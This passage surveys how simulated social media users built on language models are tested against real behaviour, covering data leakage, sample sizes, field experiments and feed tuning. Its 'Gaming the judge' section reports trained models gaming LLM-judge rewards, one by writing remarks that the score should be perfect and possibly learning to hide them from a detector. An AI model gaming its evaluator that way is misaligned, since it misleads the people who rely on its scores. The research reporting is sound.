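None of these tests is valid if the agent has already had access to the answers. The simplest leak occurs when a language model writes a user's profile from their whole timeline, including the posts the agent must later predict. Schwager and colleagues avoid this by excluding the target reply from the text they use to generate each biography.

Even when the data are split by user, information can leak between the training and test sets through shared threads. Suppose the training data contain 40 people's replies to the tram announcement, and a test user replied to the same announcement. The agent has already learned how people answered that post. Researchers therefore have to keep each thread, as well as each user, entirely on one side of the split.

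Copied jokes, slogans and lightly edited reposts are harder to find. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of leakage in tests of programming models, distinguishes exact leakage, where a test item also appears in the training data, from semantic leakage, where the training data contains something with the same meaning in different words. Searching for shared runs of words catches exact leakage, and searching for similar embeddings may catch some semantic leakage. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) added a fifth of the test data to the training data of a model that looks for security flaws in code. The model's F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11, which is more than many of the gains reported for simulated users.

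Developers of language models seldom publish their pretraining data, so leaks from that stage are the hardest to rule out. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) points out that paraphrases and translations of test material can raise scores without being detected, and argues for testing on very recent events. Recency matters for simulated users because a model trained on reports of an election result may use it when playing a voter from the week before. A model trained on the social science literature may also have learned what result the simulation is expected to produce.

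Barrie and Törnberg (2025) develop the second point in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, which criticises an experiment in which language models played the naming game. Randomly paired agents each choose a word, gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. Over many rounds the population settled on one word, which the experimenters described as a spontaneous social convention. Barrie and Törnberg described the rules to 14 models and asked what they recalled. Most identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many also predicted that everyone would converge. They argue that an outside observer can't distinguish agents that form a convention from agents that reproduce descriptions of conventions from their training data.

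In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), note that the models treated the game as one with a single partner, and that the literature does not show which word a given population will choose. Small groups of agents that stuck to a different word could also overturn an established convention, which would not be expected if the models were following a script that ends in agreement.

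The reply is convincing about the choice of word, since no training text could contain it. It is less helpful to someone simulating a platform, because published research already describes outcomes such as polarisation and herding. Asking a model whether it recognises an experiment can give a useful warning, but the answer isn't conclusive, because a model may recognise a setup without using that knowledge, or use it without being able to name the source. It is safer to choose a model whose pretraining ended before the test events, and to do the same for any model that writes the profiles.

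### How well could any agent do?

Even an ideal agent would often be wrong, because people's choices are partly random. One way to judge a model's score is to compare it with people's scores on the same task. Chen and colleagues had three annotators predict users' behaviour from the same histories the models received, shown in a searchable interface. The annotators averaged 56.11 on the benchmark's overall scale, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55.

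A better model might exceed this human score, because the annotators did not know the users and many of their mistakes came from overlooking evidence in histories of up to 32,000 tokens. Still, the score shows that the records contain usable information the models missed.

For whole populations, a simpler reference point is the distance between two random halves of the real users. A simulation should not be expected to come closer to the real users than the halves come to each other. If the halves differ by 0.02 on some measure and the simulation differs from them by 0.03, the simulation has little room to improve. If the halves differed by only 0.001, the same 0.03 would be a serious error.

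### How many users does a test need?

Zhang and colleagues held out 862 users for validation and testing. Suppose a test uses all of them, with one case each, and an agent is right in about 60 per cent of cases. The standard error of its accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 862), or 1.7 points. If two agents answer separate sets of 862 cases, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, and the 95 per cent margin is

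1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 862) = 0.046

A difference of less than 4.6 points could therefore easily be due to chance, and several of the differences researchers have reported between training methods are smaller than that.

The margin shrinks if both agents answer the same cases, because cases that both get right or both get wrong then cancel out. Only the cases on which exactly one agent is right affect the comparison. If agent A alone is right in a share b of cases, and agent B alone in a share c, the margin is

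1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose A is right in 62 per cent of cases and B in 58 per cent, with b at 10 per cent and c at 6. The margin is then 2.7 points, so the 4-point difference is unlikely to be chance. If the same results were treated as unpaired, the margin would be 4.6 points and the difference could be due to chance. Pairing narrows the margin because the two agents tend to succeed on the same easy cases. If their successes were unrelated, the two margins would be equal.

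Several cases from one user give less information than the same number from different users, because one person's cases resemble one another. With ten cases for each of 862 users and a correlation of 0.2 between a user's cases, the 8,620 cases give about as much information as 8,620 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 3,080, independent cases. Researchers can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole users instead of single cases and measuring how much the result varies.

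Such margins describe the sample of real behaviour. A simulation can have as many agents as its budget allows, so almost any difference between two simulated feeds will become statistically significant if researchers add enough agents. A significant result shows that these agents respond differently to the two feeds, but not whether people would.

### Why changed rules are the hardest case

To predict the effect of a new feed, an agent must model how people respond to posts the old feed would not have shown them. Engagement records rarely show what people passed over, and they come from a feed that depends partly on the users' own behaviour, as *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) points out.

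Suppose the old feed shows football posts only to fans, who like 20 per cent of them. An agent trained on these records learns that people like 20 per cent of football posts. Now suppose a new feed shows the posts to everyone. If 10 per cent of users are fans and the rest like 1 per cent of football posts, the true rate is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.9 per cent. Good user profiles don't solve the problem, because the records don't include anyone else's responses to football posts.

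People may also change their behaviour once the rules change. The economist Robert Lucas raised this objection to economic forecasting in 1976. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) explains that estimates from past data depend on the policies in force at the time and may not hold under a different policy, because people revise their expectations and decisions. On a platform, users who learn that angry replies no longer spread may stop writing them.

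Some researchers see language models as a partial answer to the critique. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) cites it as a reason not to rely on historical data alone, and uses simulated people driven by language models to study how behaviour adapts during a pandemic. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that language models are less exposed to it than older simulated agents, because they can reason about a new environment instead of following fixed rules. This argument is fair for a prompted model, but it doesn't show that the model adapts as people would. Fine-tuning may weaken the argument, since it ties the agent's responses more closely to behaviour under one set of platform rules.

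An experiment on X is a clear example of behaviour that depends on a platform's earlier rules. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among those already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off lowered engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, which may have been due to chance. The algorithm had led the first group to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, while the second group kept following the same accounts after the algorithm was turned off. The groups had chosen their original feeds, so they may also have differed in other ways. A simulator in which behaviour depends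 only on the current feed would predict equal and opposite effects.

### Field experiments as ground truth

The strongest test of a simulator is whether it can predict the result of an experiment on real users. Researchers finalise the agents using only data from before the experiment or from its control group, record the predicted effect, and then compare it with the measured effect.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) offers perhaps the most suitable target. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants had either the normal feed or one of five alternatives, with changes such as moving constructive posts up or adding news. The researchers recorded 196 million items that people saw and 84 million actions, so their data include the posts that users ignored.

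On average, the alternative feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Platforms are widely assumed to tune their feeds for time spent, so anyone might guess that changing a feed will reduce it, and they would be right on two of the three platforms. A simulator is worth using only if it predicts better than this guess. There is also an exception to predict on X, where the feed that replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties reduced active time, while the other four appeared to increase it.

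Most simulators could not make this prediction, because their agents choose between liking, replying and doing nothing but never close the app. The agents would need an option to stop reading, which researchers could train on logs of how far people scrolled. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues has outcomes closer to what agents already do. For example, among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised the share who followed a conservative account by 3.7 percentage points. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.5 to 7.0, so predictions of 1 and 6 points would both fit.

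Older and more famous experiments are less suitable. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) compares simulated responses to political mobilisation messages with a Facebook experiment published in 2012, which is probably covered in the training data of any recent model. A useful check is to ask the model directly what such an experiment would find. The simulation has added nothing if this direct answer is as accurate as the simulated result.

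Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, show how easily a comparison with a field experiment can make a simulator look more realistic than it is. They gave 13,835 prompted agents feeds of 40 real posts from X and replaced two or four of the posts with news. They compared the results with a YouTube experiment in which extra news recommendations led people to watch more news. Because the two studies added different amounts of news, they divided the rise in news's share of engagement by the rise in its share of the feed.

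| | Rise in share of feed (points) | Rise in share of engagement (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real YouTube users | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Agents, two news posts | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Agents, four news posts | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

Agents that picked posts at random would score 1.00, because news would make up the same share of their actions as of their feed. Although the ratios look close, with four news posts the agents scored nearer to random choice than to real users. The comparison also set likes and replies on X against videos watched on YouTube. The human result was already public.

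The same simulation produced a much larger effect that may be an artefact. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced more than four times as much engagement with news as four news posts in random positions. In the unmodified feed, 70 per cent of all engagement went to the first three posts, whatever they were about. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas the model receives the whole feed as one prompt and may give more weight to its beginning. Li, Wertz and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of this effect and suggest separating a post's rank from its place in the prompt. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), which uses screenshots of Reddit's r/popular page to study how rank affects people's attention, could provide a human benchmark.

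Other settings can hide an effect instead of creating one. If agents may take only one action per turn, two feeds that would otherwise prompt very different amounts of activity can produce the same total. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) lists such limits among the parts of a simulator that researchers should vary one at a time.

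### Does what works on simulated users work on real ones?

A company that uses simulated users to choose a design can test their usefulness by making the choice with them and then checking the result on real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this for chatbots in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user it talked to, and had 283 people compare the resulting assistants.

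The assistant trained with a prompted simulator received steadily higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 51 per cent of the time, plus or minus 4 points. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages 58 per cent of the time. Tests using simulators instead of people gave similar results. Assistants trained with prompted simulators did much worse with the fine-tuned one, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with the prompted ones. An operator could likewise check whether a feed chosen with one set of agents still wins with another set before trying it on people.

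Agreement between simulators is only a preliminary check, because they can share the same faults. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve industry studies with simulated users. In one, simulated clients compared two revisions of a contract. When the clients had detailed personas, they favoured the broader revision with models from all three companies tested. Without the personas, the broader revision went from 17 points ahead to 16 points behind with one of the models, though the prompts also differed in other ways. Zhu and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test on people.

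Passing a test by use also shows only that the simulator suits that particular use. Agents that pick the better of two feeds may still write replies no real user would write. Similarly, the search simulator described earlier was good at ranking search systems but easy to detect.

### A protocol for X

A team could run most of these tests on one platform using the logs from Stray and colleagues' experiment. It would need the participants' consent to this use and, given X's developer terms, probably the company's permission. The team could start from Llama 3.1 8B, whose pretraining data end in December 2023, nine months before the experiment began. Any model that writes profiles would need an equally early data cutoff.

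The team trains only on the control group, using records from September to November 2024. It leaves out 500 users and every thread about immigration. Each example contains the posts a person saw, in order, what they did with each one, even if they did nothing, and when they left the site. The team trains one agent with SFT alone, another with SFT and DPO, and a third model on the same amount of Reddit data. It also gives the untrained model the same prompts.

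Every comparison is paired, with ten cases per user where the records allow it. If two agents disagree about as often as in the earlier example, and cases from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, 500 users give a margin of about 1.9 points of accuracy. The team publishes its predictions and the following conditions for failure before it opens the treated groups' records.

| Test | Cases | The agent fails if |
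|---|---|---|
| New users | the 500 held-out users, September to November | its log-loss is no lower with a user's own history than with a stranger's |
| Later period | training users, January and February 2025 | each user's earlier action frequencies predict better |
| New topic | training users' replies about immigration | its stances are no closer to the real ones than the untrained model's |
| Platform | held-out users on X | the model trained on Reddit does as well |
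| Mix of actions | all cases above | its shares of likes, replies and reposts are further from the real ones than the untrained model's |
| Long run | whole threads from January and February, with agents writing every reply | simulated threads differ from real ones more than twice as much as two random halves of the real threads differ from each other |
| Changed rules | the five alternative feeds | it predicts that they reduce time on X, or misses the measured effect by more than its margin of error |

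In the last test, the agents receive the posts that each alternative feed showed its users. Stray and colleagues report that the increase of 0.32 minutes a day on X is significant at the 1 per cent level, so its 95 per cent margin is at most about 0.24 minutes. A predicted average effect below 0.08 or above 0.56 minutes a day would therefore count as a failure. Since the true result is already public, the team should not adjust the agents after seeing their prediction. Li, Wertz and colleagues recommend a stricter procedure for future work, in which researchers publish the simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people.

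An agent that passes every test except the last could still be used to study how people on X reply to posts under the current feed, but not to choose a new feed.

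## What have tests outside the training data found?

Fitted agents mostly do well on the mildest test, which is to simulate new users of the same platform. Training brought the output of Schwager and colleagues' models closer to the English replies of people who were not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' largest model correctly predicted the actions of held-out users 71 per cent of the time, up from 57 per cent before training. There is less evidence about new questions, platforms, events and feeds, and much of it does not compare the agents' behaviour with what people did.

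### New experiments and new questions

The best evidence on unfamiliar questions comes from survey experiments rather than platforms. In these experiments, groups of participants read different texts, called conditions, and researchers compare the groups' answers. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. In one experiment, participants read about Emily, the daughter of two factory workers, whose university will pay whatever her family cannot. They then rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to recommend that she study history.

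A model receives a participant's age, politics and other characteristics, along with the text and the question, and predicts the answer. Kolluri and colleagues trained models on 170 of the studies and tested them on the other 40. They used an AI agent to convert the studies' files into this format, deliberately with no manual steps. The agent accepted a conversion if the code ran without errors and produced some output, so the data may contain mistakes.

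The researchers scored accuracy by how far each prediction was from the participant's answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 4 for someone who answered 6 is off by a third of the scale, so it scores 67 per cent. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions for each condition and question. This is the average distance, as a share of the scale, that the predicted answers would have to move to match the real distribution.

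| Model | Accuracy (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 61.2 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 72.9 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| The same, prompted to reason first | 72.7 | 0.166 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| SFT with written explanations | 67.6 | 0.164 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 74.0 | 0.181 |
| Resampled human answers | – | 0.125 |

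SFT brought the distribution of answers closer to the real one but made individual predictions less accurate. As with likes and replies, accuracy can favour a model that always gives a safe answer over one that reproduces the variety in people's answers. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, five of ten men of the same age answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A model that reproduces these shares is 54 per cent accurate, while one that always answers 1 is 60 per cent accurate, even though its distribution is at a distance of 0.4 from the real one. GPT-4o's answers also varied too little, though the error was milder. On a scale from 0 to 1, their standard deviation was 0.154, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for a fine-tuned Llama model.

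DPO had the opposite effect to SFT, producing the highest accuracy but a larger distance. In each training pair, the chosen response was one participant's answer to a question, and the rejected response was a different answer from another participant. Such pairs teach a model how answers vary with people's profiles. They do little to correct the overall mix of answers, because both responses come from real people. Kolluri and colleagues apparently applied DPO without SFT first, so their results don't show what DPO would add after SFT.

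### How close is 0.151 to the best possible score?

Kolluri and colleagues describe 0.125 as the empirical best. They calculated it by drawing random samples from the real answers, with replacement, and measuring how far these samples were from the original set. Uniform guessing scores 0.203, so the fine-tuned model seems to have achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement.

However, 0.125 is high for such a large dataset. A resample of n answers is on average at most 0.5/√n from the original. SocSci210 contains about 480 answers for each combination of condition and question, so the average distance should be at most 0.023. It could reach 0.125 only if many of the groups in the test held about 16 answers or fewer. In groups this small, chance produces large distances even between sets of real people's answers. The small gap between 0.151 and 0.125 is therefore weak evidence that the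 model would reproduce the answers of a large population.

Prompting the untrained Qwen model to reason before answering also lowered its distance, from 0.205 to 0.166, almost three-quarters of the reduction from SFT.

### The gain shrinks with distance from the training data

Kolluri and colleagues repeated the test with easier splits, in which the training data included part of each study. The table gives distances for Llama 3 8B.

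| Held out | Untrained | SFT | SFT with explanations | DPO | Resampled human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the conditions | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.063 | 0.208 | 0.090 |
| A quarter of the questions | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.225 | 0.086 |
| Whole studies | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.185 | 0.125 |

SFT reduced the distance by 65 per cent for new conditions, 44 per cent for new questions and 30 per cent for new studies. The written explanations helped within familiar studies but not in new ones. For new conditions, the fine-tuned models came closer to the real answers than the resamples did, which is possible because a resample repeats some people's answers and omits others by chance.

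The result for new conditions is less impressive than it looks, because the model had seen how people answered the same question after reading other texts. If the texts changed people's answers only slightly, a model could score well by repeating those answers and ignoring the new text. Kolluri and colleagues compared distributions within each condition, not the differences between conditions. Their results therefore don't show whether fine-tuning helps predict the effect of a treatment, which someone testing a new feed needs to know.

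Newer prompted models have also narrowed the advantage of training. In a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.0 on SocSci210 without special training, while their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.1, even though its training included part of the dataset.

### From many kinds of conversation to customer service

That model comes from OdysSim, a project to train one model on many kinds of human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues combined 62 public datasets into a corpus of 21.4 million interactions, or about 10 billion tokens. The corpus includes chats with assistants, online discussions, role-play and psychological experiments. If a dataset didn't describe the speaker, a language model wrote a description from only the first 60 per cent of the conversation, so that it could not reveal how the conversation ended.

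Training took place in three stages:

1. The researchers trained a Qwen3 base model to continue the conversations in the corpus.
2. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of 23 tasks, starting from an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model.
3. They collected the specialists' best responses and fine-tuned the model from the first stage on these 58,702 examples.

The first stage made the model's writing much more like people's. Its replies matched human ones in length and used fewer than half as many typical assistant openings as those of a model trained on ordinary instruction data. Zhou and colleagues began with a base model to avoid an assistant's habits, but they report that starting this stage from instruction-tuned models gave similar results on perplexity and word overlap. With enough records of human behaviour, the starting model may matter less than they first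 argued.

The researchers also trained small models on one of five kinds of behaviour at a time, such as conversation or role-play. Perplexity was typically 1.5 to 2.7 times as high on kinds of behaviour that a model had not been trained on. A model trained on all five kinds performed almost as well as the specialist for each. The results suggest that an agent trained on one kind of platform activity will not necessarily do well at another.

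Zhou and colleagues tested a simulated customer on new material using tau-bench, in which an AI agent helps customers of a shop or an airline. The simulated customer handled 165 tasks that real people had also performed. They compared how simulated and real customers opened the conversation, gave information, asked for clarification and reacted to the agent. Each score measures the overlap between two sets, calculated as twice the shared part divided by their combined size.

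The 8-billion-parameter OdysSim model scored 93.2 for its reactions, the highest of all the simulators and just below the 93.5 for real people. Its training data included no customer-service conversations of this kind, but it did include many other conversations between people and chatbots, so the role was familiar.

DeepSeek-V3.1, a prompted model, did slightly better on the overall index. Its lead came from two other components, which measured agreement with people's answers to a survey after the conversation and how often the agent completed the task. A developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed with real customers may care more about task completion than about realistic reactions.

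### Gaming the judge

Many of the specialists were trained on scores from an LLM judge, and Zhou and colleagues found that some raised their scores without becoming more realistic. In Sotopia, a set of social role-plays, a model added remarks to the dialogue that the relationship score should be perfect. A language model used as a detector found such remarks in 20 to 25 per cent of cases. When the researchers penalised these remarks during training, the detected rate fell almost to zero. This may overstate the improvement, since a model can also learn to make the remarks harder to detect.

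Another judge subtracted points for every error it found in a reply. This led the models to write short replies such as "I'm fine", which contained little that could be wrong. Gandhi and colleagues had seen the opposite problem, when a judge that demanded complete information led to very long replies. Zhou and colleagues replaced the error count with a rubric and, for one group of tasks, also rewarded replies for matching the real ones in length and wording. The short, generic replies then disappeared.

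OdysSim averaged 64.6 across the 23 benchmark tasks, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 65.5, and was best or joint best on eight of them. But the tasks scored by a judge used the same judge configuration in testing as in training, which favours the trained model. The comparison with real customers on tau-bench is stronger evidence, because the model had not trained on that score.

### From Bluesky to survey questions

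*The Silicon Society Cookbook* reports an average gain on SimBench for models fitted to Bluesky, but the results vary widely. SimBench compares the probability a model gives each answer to a question with the share of people who chose it, and higher scores are better. The researchers trained 25 adapters for each of four models, with one adapter per group of similar Bluesky users.

| Model | Before training | Average after training | Standard deviation among adapters |
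|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur 8B | 13.23 | 12.46 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | 1.14 | 4.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.42 | 1.78 | 4.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −34.87 | −26.87 | 11.90 |

Three of the four averages rose, but adapters for the same model varied widely. For Llama, the average gain was only about a quarter of the standard deviation, so many of its adapters probably did worse than the untrained model. The improvements for Gemma and Qwen are clearer.

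Minitaur, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on choices from psychological experiments, scored 13 points higher than the ordinary Llama. Training on Bluesky posts raised Llama's score by only 1 point. Records of experiments thus seem to prepare a model for survey questions much better than social media posts do. This is understandable, because choosing an answer in an experiment resembles answering a survey far more than posting on Bluesky does.

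The researchers then let the fitted agents interact in simulated networks and surveyed their opinions at intervals. For comparison, they ran agents using a Qwen model that had not been trained on Bluesky data. These agents began in almost complete agreement and rarely changed their minds. Agents with the Bluesky adapters began with more varied opinions and changed them almost four times as often. This may be an improvement, but the researchers had no data on how real users' opinions changed, and they warn against concluding that either simulation is more realistic.

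The four models were trained on the same records but produced different predictions of how opinions would develop. Consensus fell in 83 per cent of the runs with Minitaur, 70 per cent with Qwen, 50 per cent with Llama and 36 per cent with Gemma. At least some of these predictions must be wrong about how real Bluesky users would respond. Models that fit past posts well can evidently still differ in what they predict once their agents start to influence one another.

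### From X to Weibo

Huang and colleagues trained a model on political users of X and then tested it on Weibo, where the users and topics were different. An LLM judge approved the untrained model as a simulated user in 52.08 per cent of cases and the trained one in 69.86 per cent. The judge's ratings for engagement and robustness also rose slightly. Huang and colleagues conclude that their training works across platforms.

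The result can't support this conclusion, because the paper reports only the judge's ratings for Weibo and includes no comparison with real users' posts or actions there.

The ratings also suggest that the judge was not measuring platform-specific behaviour. The untrained model scored almost the same on both platforms, 52.41 per cent on X and 52.08 on Weibo, so the Weibo cases do not seem to have been easier. Training raised approval by 7 points on X and by 18 on Weibo, even though the training data included nothing from Weibo. If the judge had been measuring how well the agents matched each platform's users, the gain would probably have been larger on X. Training may have taught the agents to sound more like social media users in general, or only to produce text that this judge rated highly.

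### Opinions after a news event

Huang and colleagues tested the simulator at the level of a whole population by exposing the agents to ten news items about the Supreme Court's abortion ruling of June 2022, almost two years after the agents' training records end. The first round included news of the ruling. Later rounds included news of the Biden administration's plans to keep covering abortion medication, and then of large protests.

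A language model classified each agent's stance on anti-abortion legislation as −1, 0 or 1. Average support fell quickly and then rose gradually. Huang and colleagues write that this mirrors the "expected public opinion trajectory", which they take as evidence that the simulation is realistic. However, they cite no poll and no measurement of what people on X wrote at the time. Matching an expected trajectory is much weaker evidence of realism than matching measured opinion, especially if the expectation was not recorded before the simulation was run.

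Part of the curve's shape also comes from smoothing. To reduce the effect of classifier errors, each score combines the previous score, with a weight of 0.8, and the new classification, with a weight of 0.2. This makes a sudden change of opinion look gradual. If every agent switched from full support to full opposition at once, the average would fall from 1 to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18. The agents also used a model released in 2024, whose training data probably included accounts of the public reaction to the ruling.

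Composta, Fontana and colleagues made a more demanding comparison with real data in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*. They simulated Twitter discussions of the 2022 Italian election with 100 prompted agents over 21 virtual days. They gave the agents political leanings, activity levels and toxicity levels taken from real Twitter users, but did not train the models on platform records. They tried two models, two starting networks and two recommendation systems, and ran each combination ten times.

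The researchers then compared the shares of simulated replies within and between four political camps with those in the real data. For replies within a camp, the smaller model reached a median correlation of 0.85 when used with one of the recommendation systems. But about 91 per cent of the within-camp correlations were not statistically significant. With only four camps, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant, so even a good simulation was unlikely to produce a significant result.

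The comparison between camps is more informative because it uses twelve values, so a correlation of 0.58 is enough to be significant. Median correlations were 0.17 to 0.4, and two-thirds of the correlations were not significant. The simulated toxicity also did not match the real pattern, as 97 to 98 per cent of correlations were not significant. In the real data, toxic replies within a camp were spread evenly over the four camps, while in an example simulation they were concentrated in two.

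Composta and colleagues compared changes in the agents' opinions only with a mathematical model, in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and their neighbours' opinions. The agents' opinions often moved in the same direction as the model's, but more abruptly. This agreement does not show that either the agents or the mathematical model describe Italian voters.

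The two simulators also produced opposite trends. Opinions in Huang and colleagues' simulation spread out over time, while those of the Italian agents drifted towards neutral. The topics, countries and agents differed, so both results could be right. But without measurements of real users' opinions, it is impossible to tell whether the trends reflect a real difference between the two debates or a tendency of the models.

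### Simulated and measured effects of a change

Most comparisons of simulated and measured effects use prompted agents, which tend to overestimate the effects. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models overestimated the effects of experimental treatments by two to ten times, and others in which the models got the direction of significant effects wrong in 10 to 32 per cent of cases.

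*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* reports that its 20,000 simulated users responded to political messages about ten times as strongly as the 61 million people in the original Facebook experiment. The simulated users saw such messages for 30 days before the election and had little contact with anything outside the network, which may explain part of the difference. The simulation overestimated the effect even though the published result may have been in the language model's training data.

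Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, made a broader comparison using 67 past tests of marketing banners on a large shopping site. For each test, they simulated 1,000 customers, each matched to a real customer who had taken part. A prompted model received the customer's profile and one of the banners, and predicted whether the customer would click. They repeated this with the other banner and compared the two click rates.

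The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70 per cent of tests, compared with 57 per cent for predicting a positive effect every time. The real results were also noisy. If the company had repeated each test on new customers, the two results would have agreed in direction only 69 per cent of the time. Hut and Masoero therefore do not regard the 70 per cent as clear evidence that the simulator could tell good banners from bad ones. When they used it to sort the banners into launch, reject and undecided, it agreed with the real results in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

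The simulated effects were also far too large, with an average error several times the typical real effect. The model reads every word of a banner when predicting whether someone would click, whereas real customers often barely notice that the banner has changed. Hut and Masoero corrected for this by simulating a period before each test, when everyone saw the old banner. They compared the predicted clicks with the real ones and used the comparison to correct the predictions for the test.

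In 16 of the tests, the correction cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, after allowing for noise in the real results, so the typical error fell to about a ninth of its earlier size. Most of the real effects were small, however, so a forecast of no effect would also have had a small error. The correction makes the simulator less extreme, but the smaller error doesn't show that the simulator can choose the better banner.

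Hut and Masoero suggest fine-tuning on customers' actual choices as a further remedy. This might help if the overreaction comes from habits the model learned as an assistant. Neither their experiment nor the comparisons with the Facebook and YouTube experiments test this, because the simulated users were prompted rather than fine-tuned.

### Tuning a feed inside the simulation

Huang and colleagues go beyond predicting the effect of a given feed and use the simulation to train the feed algorithm itself. In each round, the algorithm chooses which posts to show to which users, then uses the agents' reactions to adjust its later choices. It scores each pair of user and post by adding the expected reward to an estimate of how much too low that expectation may be. The second term leads the algorithm to try pairs on which it has little data.

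One of their goals was to bring users with opposing views into contact without making the platform more toxic. The reward for showing a post is

(difference in stance / 2) × weight of the reaction × max(0, 1 − 4 × toxicity)

Suppose the writer of a post has a stance of 0.8 and the reader has a stance of −0.6. If the reader's reaction has a weight of 1 and a toxicity of 0.05, the reward is 0.7 × 1 × 0.8, or 0.56. A reaction with a toxicity of 0.25 or more gets a reward of 0.

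| Feed | Share of interactions across viewpoints | Toxicity | Average stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| UCB, a standard learning algorithm | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Huang and colleagues' algorithm | 0.56 | 0.039 | 0.376 |

The tuned feed raised the share of interactions between people with opposing views from 4 to 56 per cent and lowered toxicity. In a separate experiment, a similar algorithm controlled how widely users' posts spread and reduced the share of agents affected by misinformation from 40 to 24 per cent.

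The tuned feed also moved the agents' average stance by 0.36 towards support for anti-abortion legislation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The reward does not penalise such a shift, and Huang and colleagues don't discuss it. The shift does not seem to be an inevitable result of more contact between opposing sides, because UCB produced almost as much contact and left the average nearly unchanged. Either a feed meant to encourage dialogue would also have pushed real users towards one side, or the simulator has made a large error. The spread of opinions barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48, although Huang and colleagues write that it narrowed and present this as a sign of greater diversity. A narrower spread would suggest less diversity.

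### How a tuned feed exploits the simulator's errors

A simulator's errors do more damage when an algorithm searches for the feed with the best simulated result. The algorithm can't distinguish a feed that works well on people from one whose effect the simulator overestimates, so it will tend to choose a feed whose effect the simulator greatly overestimates.

Suppose a company simulates 100 feeds and picks the one with the best result. The feeds' real effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the simulator adds an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If both follow a normal distribution, the chosen feed will have an average simulated gain of 5.6 points but an average real gain of only 1.1. With a perfect simulator, the real gain would average about 2.5 points. Testing more feeds would increase the simulated gain much faster than the real one.

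Averaging over more runs reduces random errors of this kind but not systematic ones, because the agents make the same mistake every time. For example, some real users might answer opposing views with insults, while the agents simulating them reply politely. Showing these users opposing posts would then earn a high reward in the simulation, so the algorithm would learn to do it often, and the same feed would produce more insults on the real platform.

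Errors in toxicity therefore matter most for Huang and colleagues' reward, and there is reason to expect them. Pagan and colleagues found that toxicity still distinguished generated replies from human ones after they improved the prompts and fine-tuned the models. The prompted Italian agents also failed to reproduce who was toxic to whom. The low toxicity under the tuned feed could therefore be due to the agents rather than the feed.

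If the agents favour posts that come first in the prompt, a feed algorithm could exploit that too. Li and colleagues' simulation of news on X may have this flaw. In it, moving two added news posts from random positions to the top of the feed raised news posts' share of engagement from 7.6 to 40.8 per cent. An algorithm that controlled the order would soon put whatever it was promoting at the top, whether or not real users would respond as strongly.

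In the same simulation, attributing the two posts to celebrities with verified accounts, while leaving them in random positions, raised this share to 15.0 per cent. Li and colleagues know of no comparable experiment with people, so this effect could be real or another weakness of the model. In either case, an algorithm that could also change a post's displayed source would use this effect.

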